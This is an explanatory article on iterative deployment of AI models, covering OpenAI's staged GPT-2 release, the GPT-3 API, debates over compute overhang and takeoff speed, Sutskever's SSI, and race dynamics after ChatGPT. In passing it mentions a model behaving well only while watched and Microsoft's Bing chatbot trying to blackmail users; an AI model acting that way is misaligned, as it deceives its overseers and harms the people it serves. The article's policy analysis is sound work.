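# Iterative deployment: releasing AI in small steps so that society can adapt

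## What iterative deployment is and how it began

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a series of artificial intelligence (AI) models, each modestly more capable than the last, and using the experience of each release to prepare for the next. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is its best-known advocate. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described the practice as "gradually putting increasingly capable AI into people's hands", so that they can benefit from it while society adjusts. Some critics argue that each release pushes rival developers to hurry, and others that experience with weak systems will not carry over to strong ones. Others want developers to slow down or restrict access to their most capable models.

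People often confuse iterative deployment with staged release, which is narrower. In a staged release, a developer provides a single model, or one family of models, in parts or to widening groups of users over weeks or months. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a paper on release methods, describes the time between stages as time to watch for malicious users and research possible harms. Iterative deployment spans successive generations of models, each clearly more capable than the last. A developer can do both by releasing each generation in stages.

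Closed testing comes before public release and involves only staff and invited outsiders. A developer can also use a model in its own work first, which is called internal deployment, and sometimes it never releases that model publicly. In a one-time launch, the developer works in private until the system seems finished, then releases it to everyone, with no weaker version already in use to learn from.

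How small the steps must be is an open question. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said the method works best when releases are very frequent and differ little from one another (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He doubted that OpenAI's releases would always meet that condition, since some new systems could differ a good deal from earlier ones.

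### From training to release

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, a computer changes them little by little until the model predicts text well. Developers now usually train the model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

OpenAI's March 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, describes evaluating models throughout training and after release, and bringing in outsiders for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). OpenAI reports on these tests in a system card, a document that accompanies the model. Under the rules it described in 2024, the company rated each model's risk from Low to Critical in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and would release a model only if its risk was Medium or lower after safeguards.

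Iterative deployment goes beyond a testing programme because the developer uses what it learns from public use to shape the tests and safeguards for the next model. OpenAI has argued for this approach since 2023 on the grounds that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab."

The developer's control over a model after release depends on how the model is released. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and users reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. The developer can monitor the traffic, close an account, add a filter, replace the model with a corrected version or switch it off. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters for download. Anyone can then run a copy on their own hardware and retrain it, often removing its safeguards,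 and the developer cannot recall it.

OpenAI illustrates the difference with a joint operation it ran with Microsoft against state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the hackers had had the weights, they could have run the models themselves without going through OpenAI. But hosting a model only gives the developer this control if the weights stay secure. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi distinguishes open from closed iterative deployment, and thinks a developer can responsibly move much faster with the closed kind because it has better options if something goes wrong.

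### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could produce a page or more of coherent prose, and about half its attempts on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable. It also repeated itself and sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water.

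OpenAI worried that its model wrote well enough to be misused. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work. It wanted the delay to give the field time to discuss such models, and promised to return to the subject in six months.

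Many researchers objected. Some thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Two articles in The Gradient took opposite sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* asked for full publication, while *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that developers must get used to weighing misuse before they publish.

In May OpenAI released a second, larger version and gave its approach a name, staged release. Two more versions followed. The dates below come from the company's final report on the episode, by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. (OpenAI's early posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.)

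| Date (2019) | Model released | Released alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

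Between stages, four outside institutions studied the models, including sizes not yet released to the public. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism examined how useful it could be to extremists. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied statistical detection of the text. The sharing agreement required partners to report every four weeks and to submit manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral board to choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing it after reporting unflattering results.

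In August, OpenAI reported Cornell research in which 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. OpenAI said findings like this made it more cautious. In November, it considered Cornell's results for different model sizes. On a ten-point credibility scale, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small final gain as a reason to release the full model. That reasoning holds only if one has already accepted the risk of the 774-million-parameter model, which was public by then and could not be recalled.

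The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on four sets of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist), and it produced propaganda consistent with each ideology. An existing detector missed most of this propaganda, but it almost never mistook human writing for machine writing. Even one or two flagged texts in a hundred from the same source would therefore give an investigator grounds for suspicion.

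Detecting generated text got harder as the models grew. OpenAI's simple detector was right 88% of the time on unrestricted output from the smallest model and 74% on output from the largest. The stronger detector it released in November reached about 95% on the largest. The company thought a working system would need about 99.9%, and concluded that platforms would also have to rely on human judgment and on data about accounts and posting patterns.

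Solaiman and colleagues looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring online forums with a history of disinformation and organised hate. Some users discussed abusing the model, which the researchers attributed to press coverage of the February announcement. Most of these users had a weak grasp of the technology, and the discussion had faded by mid-May. The researchers saw no sign of anyone writing code for misuse. They acknowledged that their method could not detect skilled criminals or states, and said that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The monitoring therefore provided decent evidence about amateurs but almost none about the most capable attackers.

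By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a copy but dropped the plan after talking with researchers. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the weights of their replica that month. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied, and said that the two students had no earlier experience with language models. They argued that delaying release protects nobody when so many people could replicate the model, and that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

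So a model of GPT-2's full size was public some months before OpenAI released its own. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was completing its plan mainly to give the field a full test case. It still did not release the training data. The Brown students' substitute, OpenWebText, was the most downloaded dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early 2023, with about 1.2 million downloads in February, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

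Staged release did gain time, but how much depended on how soon rivals and students could copy the model. Solaiman and colleagues reported that they had mostly failed to find out how far other groups had got with their copies, and they urged AI labs to talk to one another before publishing. A few groups followed OpenAI's example, including the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which also released their news-writing model Grover in stages.

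### GPT-3 and the hosted interface

OpenAI changed its release method for GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. On 11 June 2020 it opened access through an API, at first as a private test for approved applicants, and did not publish the weights. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering access through an API instead of releasing the weights. Sales would help pay for its research. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations could have used the weights. And with an API, the company could widen access gradually and respond to misuse, whereas it could not adjust an open model that turned out to be harmful.

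Customers had to pass a review before their application went live. OpenAI asked who the end users were, how the customer would deal with misuse, and how open-ended the product was. It treated a tool that let anyone generate unlimited text from any prompt as riskier than one with a fixed topic, a length limit or a person checking the output. It said it would cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalisation or fake grassroots campaigns.

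This changed what OpenAI could learn from a release. With GPT-2, it had searched public forums for signs of how people were using the model on their own machines, but every request to GPT-3 went through its servers. In its 2024 comment, the company said it had learned from several years of running the API how people misuse models at that level. But outside researchers could no longer study the model's internals, and OpenAI itself counts such research among the benefits of open weights.

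The commercial motive drew attention at once. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that a company that had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse now wanted to sell the technology. By September, when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for the API. Safety and business arguments both favoured releasing the model through an API, so it is hard to tell how much safety influenced the decision.

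### The dispute over what GPT-2 showed

OpenAI returned to the subject in its March 2025 statement, which described two views of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most mental work as well as a person, might arrive. On the discontinuous view, AGI arrives suddenly, and developers can only practice for it by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power." OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2 this way. On the continuous view, which OpenAI now holds, developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe, so they should deploy iteratively.

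Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had helped plan the GPT-2 release, objected on the social network X. In posts that Nolan quotes, he wrote that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, because the company had published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He also wrote that "none of" the caution rested on a discontinuous view of AGI. He suspected that the new history was meant to make concern look alarmist and to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone could act.

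The 2019 documents support Brundage's account of the motive. The February announcement focuses on fake news, impersonation and spam, and doesn't mention a sudden leap to AGI. It does present the decision partly as practice for later, more dangerous models, which gives OpenAI's account some support. But the company wrote then that it expected its safety concerns to "grow over time", which is closer to expecting gradual change than a sudden leap.

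Brundage overstates the case in calling the GPT-2 release "100%" consistent with iterative deployment. In February OpenAI had published no schedule for releasing the larger models. The term "staged release" first appeared in the May update, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the company's earlier stance. Most of the lessons came from partner laboratories and from monitoring forums, and only some came from ordinary use. The release became incremental within three months of the announcement, but this does not establish that OpenAI had planned it that way from the start.

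A year later, OpenAI's chief executive, in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), called the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment. This agrees with Brundage about how the approach began. Altman also explained the caution by uncertainty about the effects on society, as OpenAI had in its 2024 comment. Among the company's explanations, only the March 2025 statement traces the caution to an expected jump.

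The worry about GPT-2 was wrong as a forecast of visible harm within nine months, but the caution is easier to defend as a decision under uncertainty. thezvi argues that nobody knew what the full model would do in public, and that releasing in steps lets a developer find out while it can still stop. This protection was only partial for GPT-2, because OpenAI could withhold the next size but could not recall a model it had already released.

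## The case for releasing in small steps

OpenAI set out the general case for iterative deployment in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. The company argued that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one, and that releasing weaker systems first reduces the number of situations in which humanity has only "one shot to get it right." Others, including some who doubt the conclusion, have since filled in steps that OpenAI left implicit. The case combines five claims, each of which needs a different premise, so a reader can accept some and reject the rest.

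### Five claims and their premises

Real use reveals faults that testing misses, because millions of users try things that no test team thought to check. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it hard to plan "in a vacuum", and that it wanted a tight loop of release, learning and correction. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has compared AI with older kinds of engineering. Aeroplanes crash much less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, mostly because people used both, noticed failures and fixed them. He could not think of a field in which engineers had made a product safe mainly by thinking about safety.

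The case for releasing in small steps assumes that failures are noticeable and survivable. A plane crash is terrible, but everyone knows it happened, investigators can look for the cause, and the industry carries on. The comparison with aviation is weaker for faults that stay hidden, such as a model's behaving well only while people are watching, and it fails for faults so destructive that nobody gets to correct them.

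A second claim is that people and institutions adapt only to what they have experienced. OpenAI said that a gradual transition would let people experience AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves, and give governments time to regulate and the economy time to adjust. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told TIME in May 2023 that society could manage this, because people are "much smarter and savvier" than many supposed experts think. He thought part of OpenAI's job was to put the technology where people could see it, and he left institutions and civil society to work out what they wanted.

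Releasing in small steps works only if people use each new capability and have time to respond before the next one arrives. But OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, and that the gap between how most people used AI and what it could do was "immense." A public release lets people try a new capability, but a customer who uses a very capable model to tidy up emails learns little about what else it can do.

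OpenAI also argued that early mistakes do less harm than late ones, since people can work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low." The blogger Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), described a related argument that he suspected lay behind the company's statement, though he was sceptical of it. In this argument, an AI will at some point do something frightening enough to convince everyone the danger is real. It would be better for this to happen five years before AI systems can build superweapons than five months before, because governments and researchers need time to respond.

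This argument assumes that people will learn the right lesson from a minor mistake and still apply it when mistakes become serious. Alexander's own example is discouraging. Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to blackmail its users in early 2023, and people laughed it off because nobody was harmed.

One reason to release AI in many small steps rather than one large one is that problems are easier to diagnose. If a new model is only slightly stronger than the last, its developer has a fair idea of what it can do, most of the old safeguards still apply, and there are fewer possible causes to check when something goes wrong. The public also already has tools almost as strong, so whoever gets the new model first gains only a small advantage. These benefits assume that a small technical improvement produces a small change in what people can do with the model, and that the steps are far enough apart.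 Engineers may be able to manage ten small improvements in two months, but legislatures work too slowly to adapt between them, so for them the effect is the same as one large step.

The last claim, which OpenAI made in 2023, is that wide access would decentralise power and bring more people's ideas into research. OpenAI also listed an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) among the gravest dangers. In 2026 Altman described a choice between a future in which a few companies control superintelligence and one in which that power is decentralised among people.

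This claim assumes that access to a model gives people some of the power of owning it. That is only partly true of a hosted model, because the control that lets a developer correct its mistakes also keeps power with the developer. Releasing the weights would spread power further, but the developer would lose that control. In either case, wide access is desirable only if it helps defenders at least as much as attackers.

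### How OpenAI's reasoning changed

In 2023 OpenAI made its support for continuous deployment conditional. It wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, in which case it would "significantly change" its plans. It listed harms such as empowering malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and "accelerating an unsafe race." It also wrote that it was becoming more cautious as its systems came closer to AGI, and that it would act as if the risks were existential.

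This commitment was real but vague. OpenAI did not say how it would recognise an unsafe race, who would decide, or what it would do instead, so an outsider could never show that the condition had been met. Alexander raised the same problem with the company's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, which promised that OpenAI would stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Alexander asked who would judge which projects were safety-conscious and how close they were, and suggested that the company publish firmer conditions for acting on the promise.

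By March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI was describing release as a safety measure. If progress is continuous, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." It did not repeat the promise about an unsafe race. It accepted that a model's risks might one day outweigh its benefits, and said it could then test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed but not the AI itself. These steps would narrow a release, whereas in 2023 the company had spoken of changing the whole plan. OpenAI has since limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" before its public launch on 9 July 2026, though it did so at the request of US officials who wanted time to assess the model, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*.

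In the March 2025 statement, OpenAI also claimed less about what a developer can learn, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later systems and new training methods. That November, in *AI progress and recommendations*, the company described two schools of thought about the future. In one, AI spreads as the printing press and the internet did, and society has a chance to adapt with ordinary policy tools. In the other, superintelligence develops and spreads at a speed humanity has never seen, and ordinary regulation may not do much. OpenAI thought the world should prepare for both. It said safety research could inform whether the whole field should slow down as it nears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of building their successors.

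Altman's *Our principles*, published in April 2026, made iterative deployment part of a broader idea called resilience. Altman wrote that society has to contend with each new level of capability, and that no single laboratory can secure a good outcome. If a model could help someone create a new pathogen, the world would need countermeasures that work against any pathogen. If models get better at hacking, defenders need to use them quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. Altman added that, besides iterative deployment, OpenAI's safety strategy must include making the systems themselves safe.

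This moved much of the burden from the developer to the rest of society. In the 2023 version, the developer learns from each release and corrects its product, while society gets used to it. In the 2026 version, other companies, governments and the public also have to build defences, on a timetable that OpenAI and its rivals largely set. Altman promised significant money from the OpenAI Foundation for this work. He also expected that the company would at times have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work." That comes closest to the old promise to change course, but neither statement specifies what would trigger it. In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and called for agreed limits on superintelligence, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants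 limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

### Why the case depends on continuous progress

OpenAI says its strategy follows from the view that AI progress is continuous. If that view is right, each model resembles the next closely enough that developers can learn about the next one from its faults. If progress instead jumps suddenly to AGI, public use before the jump would teach developers about the wrong kind of system, and they might have no time to learn afterward.

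OpenAI called the release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test" because people's judgments of it depended on how they already expected AI to progress. Those who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn about safety, while those who expected a jump saw a setback, because the product would do nothing to prepare anyone for that jump.

Progress can be smooth and still too fast for society to adapt. If capability rose smoothly from human level to far beyond it in four months, engineers might learn something from each version, but courts, schools and parliaments would hardly have begun to react. Finding faults mainly requires successive models to be similar, while adapting to them also requires time.

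Researchers who study takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, try to estimate how much time society will have to adapt. In a report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson argues that an earlier period matters more, in which AI goes from having a huge impact while still below human level to being able to do practically all mental work. Iterative deployment is most useful in that earlier period, when models are capable enough for people to learn something relevant from them and, with luck, still weak enough for people to recover from the models' errors. The public will live through many generations of such models if the period lasts ten years, but perhaps only one or two if it lasts six months.

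OpenAI's own forecast poses a problem for iterative deployment. The company wrote in 2023 that an AGI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that started slowly would probably go "pretty quickly in the final stages." The steps would then come closest together when the models were most dangerous. OpenAI's answer was that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, so even as the company first described it, the strategy depended on the cooperation of other developers.

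A developer whose models improve gradually can still surprise the public with a large jump if it keeps its best models for internal use or skips releasing a generation. Iterative deployment therefore works only if releases keep up with what the developer has built.

In 2025, OpenAI pointed to years of steady growth in models' usefulness as evidence that AI progress is continuous. This is good evidence about the systems built so far, but weaker evidence about systems that can do AI research themselves. The company said it was open to being wrong about how progress would unfold.

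### Compute overhang and the wish for short timelines

*Planning for AGI and beyond* also considered whether AGI would arrive soon or late, and whether the takeoff that followed would be fast or slow. Altman and many colleagues thought the safest combination was an early arrival with a slow takeoff. They wrote that an early arrival seemed to make coordination easier and a slow takeoff more likely, "due to less of a compute overhang". The journalist Garrison Lovely quoted the passage in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024).

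A compute overhang is a stock of computing power that nobody is yet using to train or run the most capable AI. It would let capability jump suddenly once development resumed or someone found a better method. If training the first human-level system takes every suitable chip a company can obtain, the company must wait years for new chips and data centres before it can train a system with ten times as much computing power. But if the same system arrives a decade later, when chips are so plentiful that it needs only a hundredth of the company's stock, the company could scale up a hundredfold almost at once, or run a hundred times as many copies.

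Alexander's reconstruction adds a reason for researchers to work hard now. They will find most of the easy ways to get more out of each chip, and further progress will then depend on buying more hardware, which is slow and conspicuous. If they hold back, the first AI that is somewhat smarter than people might find those improvements itself and quickly become much smarter without anyone noticing. The aim is to spend as long as possible with systems that are dangerous enough to be worth studying but still manageable, and that might even help with the safety research.

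Regulation could produce an overhang too. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives the example of a moratorium on large training runs, during which chips would keep improving and piling up. So people who accept the overhang argument often oppose pauses. An overhang could also come from a breakthrough in computing technology or a sudden rush of investment.

Under this argument, giving up time now to gain time later makes sense only if the later time is worth more. The same essay argues that it is, because researchers learn more during takeoff than before it. Alexander was less sure. Safety researchers told him that existing models already kept them fully occupied, and that they would prefer to understand these properly before the next generation came. One thought the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing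 worth experimenting on. Alexander also doubted that companies that had hurried for years would behave responsibly when the plan required it.

The overhang argument is a reason to build AI quickly, which a company could do without releasing anything. It also conflicts with the claim about adaptation, which is a reason to leave long gaps between releases. Alexander wrote that a developer that took the adaptation claim seriously would release one model, wait until society had fully adapted and researchers had learned all they could, and only then release another. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. He considered OpenAI gradualist only in the sense that it did not work in secret and then release everything at once.

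The overhang argument became harder for OpenAI to use a year later. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion for chip production. Lovely predicted that Altman would not get it, but calculated that even one per cent of the sum would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. If a shortage of chips would keep takeoff slow, a company that works to end the shortage makes a fast takeoff more likely.

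Compute can be switched suddenly to a new use even if it is never idle. A data centre that serves chatbot users today could be training a much larger model next month, or running thousands of copies of an AI researcher. So OpenAI would give only a partial answer if it replied that an overhang consists of unused compute and that it uses every chip it buys. More chips may well bring AGI sooner, as Altman wanted, but they also make a fast takeoff easier.

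Altman acknowledged in *Our principles* that buying huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue looks "weird". He explained it by a belief in universal prosperity, since somebody has to build the infrastructure if everyone is to have cheap and capable AI. That is a coherent reason to expand compute, but it is unrelated to keeping takeoff slow, and Altman did not return to the overhang. The general overhang argument may still be sound, but it no longer gives OpenAI much reason to hurry.

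### Sutskever's plan to release nothing until the end

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and longtime chief scientist of OpenAI, chose the opposite strategy when he left in May 2024. The following month he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. *Safe Superintelligence Inc* (2024), its founding statement, described a "straight-shot" laboratory with one goal and one product. The laboratory would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, free from product cycles and short-term commercial pressure. GZERO Media reported that Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI's first product would be the safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. He compared the safety he had in mind to nuclear safety rather than online content moderation.

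The plan gives up everything that could be learned from public use of weaker systems, but it offers independence in return. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, Sutskever said that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces them to make difficult trade-offs, and that there is merit in staying out of it until the work is ready.

By then, however, when asked whether SSI still meant to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe." He said the company might change its plan if the work took much longer than expected, or because there is value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where it can affect people. He also said that he now placed more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", and that SSI might include this in its plans.

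Sutskever's reason was that people cannot imagine powerful AI from descriptions. He compared the attempt to a young person trying to imagine being old and frail, and thought that even most people who work on AI fail at it. Seeing an AI do something is a different experience from reading an essay about it. He predicted that once AI visibly becomes powerful, developers will become much more paranoid about safety, fierce competitors will work together on it, and governments and the public will want to act. This is a strong form of the claim that gradual release helps society adapt, and it counts developers among the people who need to adapt.

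He also played down the difference between the two strategies, saying that any plan would involve a gradual release and the question is what to release first. He pictured the first superintelligence as an eager and very fast learner, like a brilliant 15-year-old, that would go into different jobs and learn them by trial and error. But that would be a staged release of one extremely capable system. People would still learn from its use, though without the protection of making their first mistakes with a weak system.

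Sutskever's change of mind carries some weight because it went against his company's founding plan and he had no product to defend. SSI still faces some commercial pressure. By July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or research paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). That month the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment and a partnership that would increase SSI's compute tenfold. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pressing for a product. It added that one of them, Gavin Baker, had said a first language model would launch within days, but Sutskever did not comment.

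### Did the reasons come after the product?

Some critics suspect that OpenAI wanted to sell its models and found the safety argument afterwards. Alexander compared *Planning for AGI and beyond* to an excellent statement on climate change from an oil company that has no plans to stop drilling. He did not want to believe that OpenAI was just a normal corporation saying nice things to defuse criticism, but he thought the possibility deserved serious consideration. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the company's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI had publicly promised 20% of its compute to that research a year earlier, but Leike said his team had struggled to get computing power, and five people familiar with the team's work supported his account to Fortune (2024).

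Documents from before ChatGPT partly rebut the charge. In its Charter, OpenAI had already warned about a late race to AGI that left no time for safety precautions. It had also studied GPT-2's effects between stages of its release, and had defended the GPT-3 API partly as a way to respond to misuse. The ideas of learning from use and keeping the ability to correct mistakes therefore predate ChatGPT.

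The argument for speed is harder to trace back, since neither the GPT-2 announcement nor the API announcement mentions a compute overhang or a preference for short timelines. In 2019 OpenAI used the case for small steps to justify holding back its largest model for nine months, but by 2023 it used that case to justify releasing new models. Altman's account of how GPT-2 led to iterative deployment is a recollection from seven years later, so it cannot show what anyone intended at the time. OpenAI probably held the core of the argument early and added the parts that favour moving fast once it had a successful product and a lead to protect.

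Even if the whole argument had been invented to justify sales, it could still be correct. A drug company profits from its drug, but trials still show whether the drug works. Similarly, OpenAI's revenue does not affect whether public use exposes hidden faults, whether progress is continuous, or whether scarce compute would slow a takeoff.

OpenAI's motive matters for predicting what it will do. Releasing models often and widely is good for business, so OpenAI would probably do it whether or not it believed the safety argument. Its conduct is better evidence of its motive when the argument calls for something that would hurt its business, such as waiting until people have adapted, changing course if a race becomes unsafe, or leaving compute scarce. OpenAI set no threshold for doing any of these in its statements of 2023, 2025 and 2026.

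## The case that public releases speed up the race

Critics of iterative deployment argue that the main lesson rivals take from a release is to hurry. OpenAI has shared this worry since its 2018 Charter. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, calls this "acceleration risk", the danger that racing between developers lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings powerful AI sooner.

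Evidence for one of these harms doesn't settle the others, because they can occur separately. Competition might cut the time companies spend on testing without bringing more capable systems any sooner, if a shortage of chips or ideas limits the pace of research. Or it might bring those systems sooner while each company tests as thoroughly as before.

### How one launch could hurry everyone

Critics argue that public releases speed up the race partly by revealing demand. Until someone launches a chatbot, nobody knows whether the public wants one, and a cautious manager can reasonably say that launching isn't worth the risk of embarrassment. Once a competitor has millions of users, other companies can see what they lose by waiting.

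A launch also shows rivals what is possible, which makes it easier for them to look for a way to do it. Even if the developer hosts the model and keeps its weights and training methods secret, competitors can use the product, see how good it is and drop approaches that look worse.

After a public release, investors back new companies, and established ones move engineers and budgets to the new field. The chips and engineers behind one product can also go toward building the next, stronger model. In *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, the company that makes the chatbot Claude wrote that using AI in AI research could make the transition to very capable systems "especially swift." If so, an early speedup of a few months could grow into a larger one.

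Finally, every developer has less time for safety. Suppose two companies each have a model that they would like to test for six months. If one expects the other to launch in three months, it loses customers for every week it keeps testing after that, so it plans to launch in three months too. The other company reasons the same way. Both then test for less time than they would if they could rely on each other to wait, although neither cares less about safety than before.

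People with different concerns make this argument. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, described "a race to the bottom" in *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*. She worried that products were being released before anyone fully understood their behaviour, uses and misuses. She also wanted people to focus on the harms AI already causes before far-off ones.

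Katja Grace's essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) came out three weeks after ChatGPT. She observed that people who feared AI might cause human extinction already tended to accept a rule against actively speeding it up, and she urged them to consider actively slowing it down. She suggested, among other things, that AI laboratories choose policies that slow other laboratories, such as publishing less research that rivals could use. By that standard, releasing a hugely popular product is one of the worst things a laboratory could do, because it encourages rivals to speed up.

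### What happened after ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with little ceremony, as a free "research preview." VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* described it as an early demo and also covered another new OpenAI model. OpenAI called the launch "the latest step" in its iterative deployment, and said that lessons from GPT-3 and Codex, its code-writing model, had shaped the safeguards.

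ChatGPT was a small technical step. It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, and OpenAI's business customers were already using that technology through the API. The chat format and free access for anyone with a web browser were new. More than a million people signed up within five days.

Google's reaction is the critics' best evidence. According to Axios' *How ChatGPT rewired the tech world* (2023), Google's internal progress on this kind of AI had matched or exceeded OpenAI's before ChatGPT, but Google had held back from releasing it publicly because of concerns about potential harms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (January 2023), drawing on interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta, reported that Google had issued a "code red" about launching AI products and proposed a "green lane" to speed up their review. It also reported that Meta employees were circulating memos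 urging the company to speed up its approval process.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February. Some of its staff considered the announcement hasty, and the company's market value then fell by about $100 billion. Bard opened to the public in March. By the end of the year, Axios reported, Google was putting AI-written summaries at the top of search results and had begun to turn DeepMind, its AI research laboratory, into a unit focused on products.

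Microsoft also moved quickly, launching its Bing chatbot about ten weeks after ChatGPT. Its haste is a poor example of one developer provoking another, though it does show how much capital a successful demonstration can attract. Microsoft was OpenAI's investor and partner, and it planned to build the technology into its office software and sell access to other businesses. Other large companies were cutting costs that winter but were reluctant to cut back on AI, and they made a point of telling investors so, as Bove (2023) reported in *Big tech is making big AI promises in earnings calls*.

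ChatGPT's launch also set companies racing in China. CNAS's *China's Censors Are Afraid of What Chatbots Might Say* reported in March 2023 that virtually every major Chinese technology company wanted its own chatbot, and that the search company Baidu was about to release one. According to Zeng's *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), ChatGPT's success made China anxious about losing ground in technology and strategy, but it also raised fears about ideology and the security of the regime, and the Chinese government responded with measures to regulate generative AI.

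This episode strongly supports the critics' claims about demand and money. It gives weaker support to the claim that a release shows rivals what is possible, since Google's researchers already knew. The employees' accounts are good evidence that managers wanted shorter safety reviews, but they don't establish how many weeks of review the companies actually cut, or whether a longer review would have caught anything.

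Iterative deployment relies on small steps in capability to keep shocks small, but ChatGPT's release caused an enormous shock even though it was a small step in capability. How strongly rivals react seems to depend less on how much better a model is than on how many people can suddenly use it.

### Anthropic's delay and *Decoding Intentions*

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, could have released a chatbot before OpenAI did. It trained an early version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It opened Claude to customers in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT's release.

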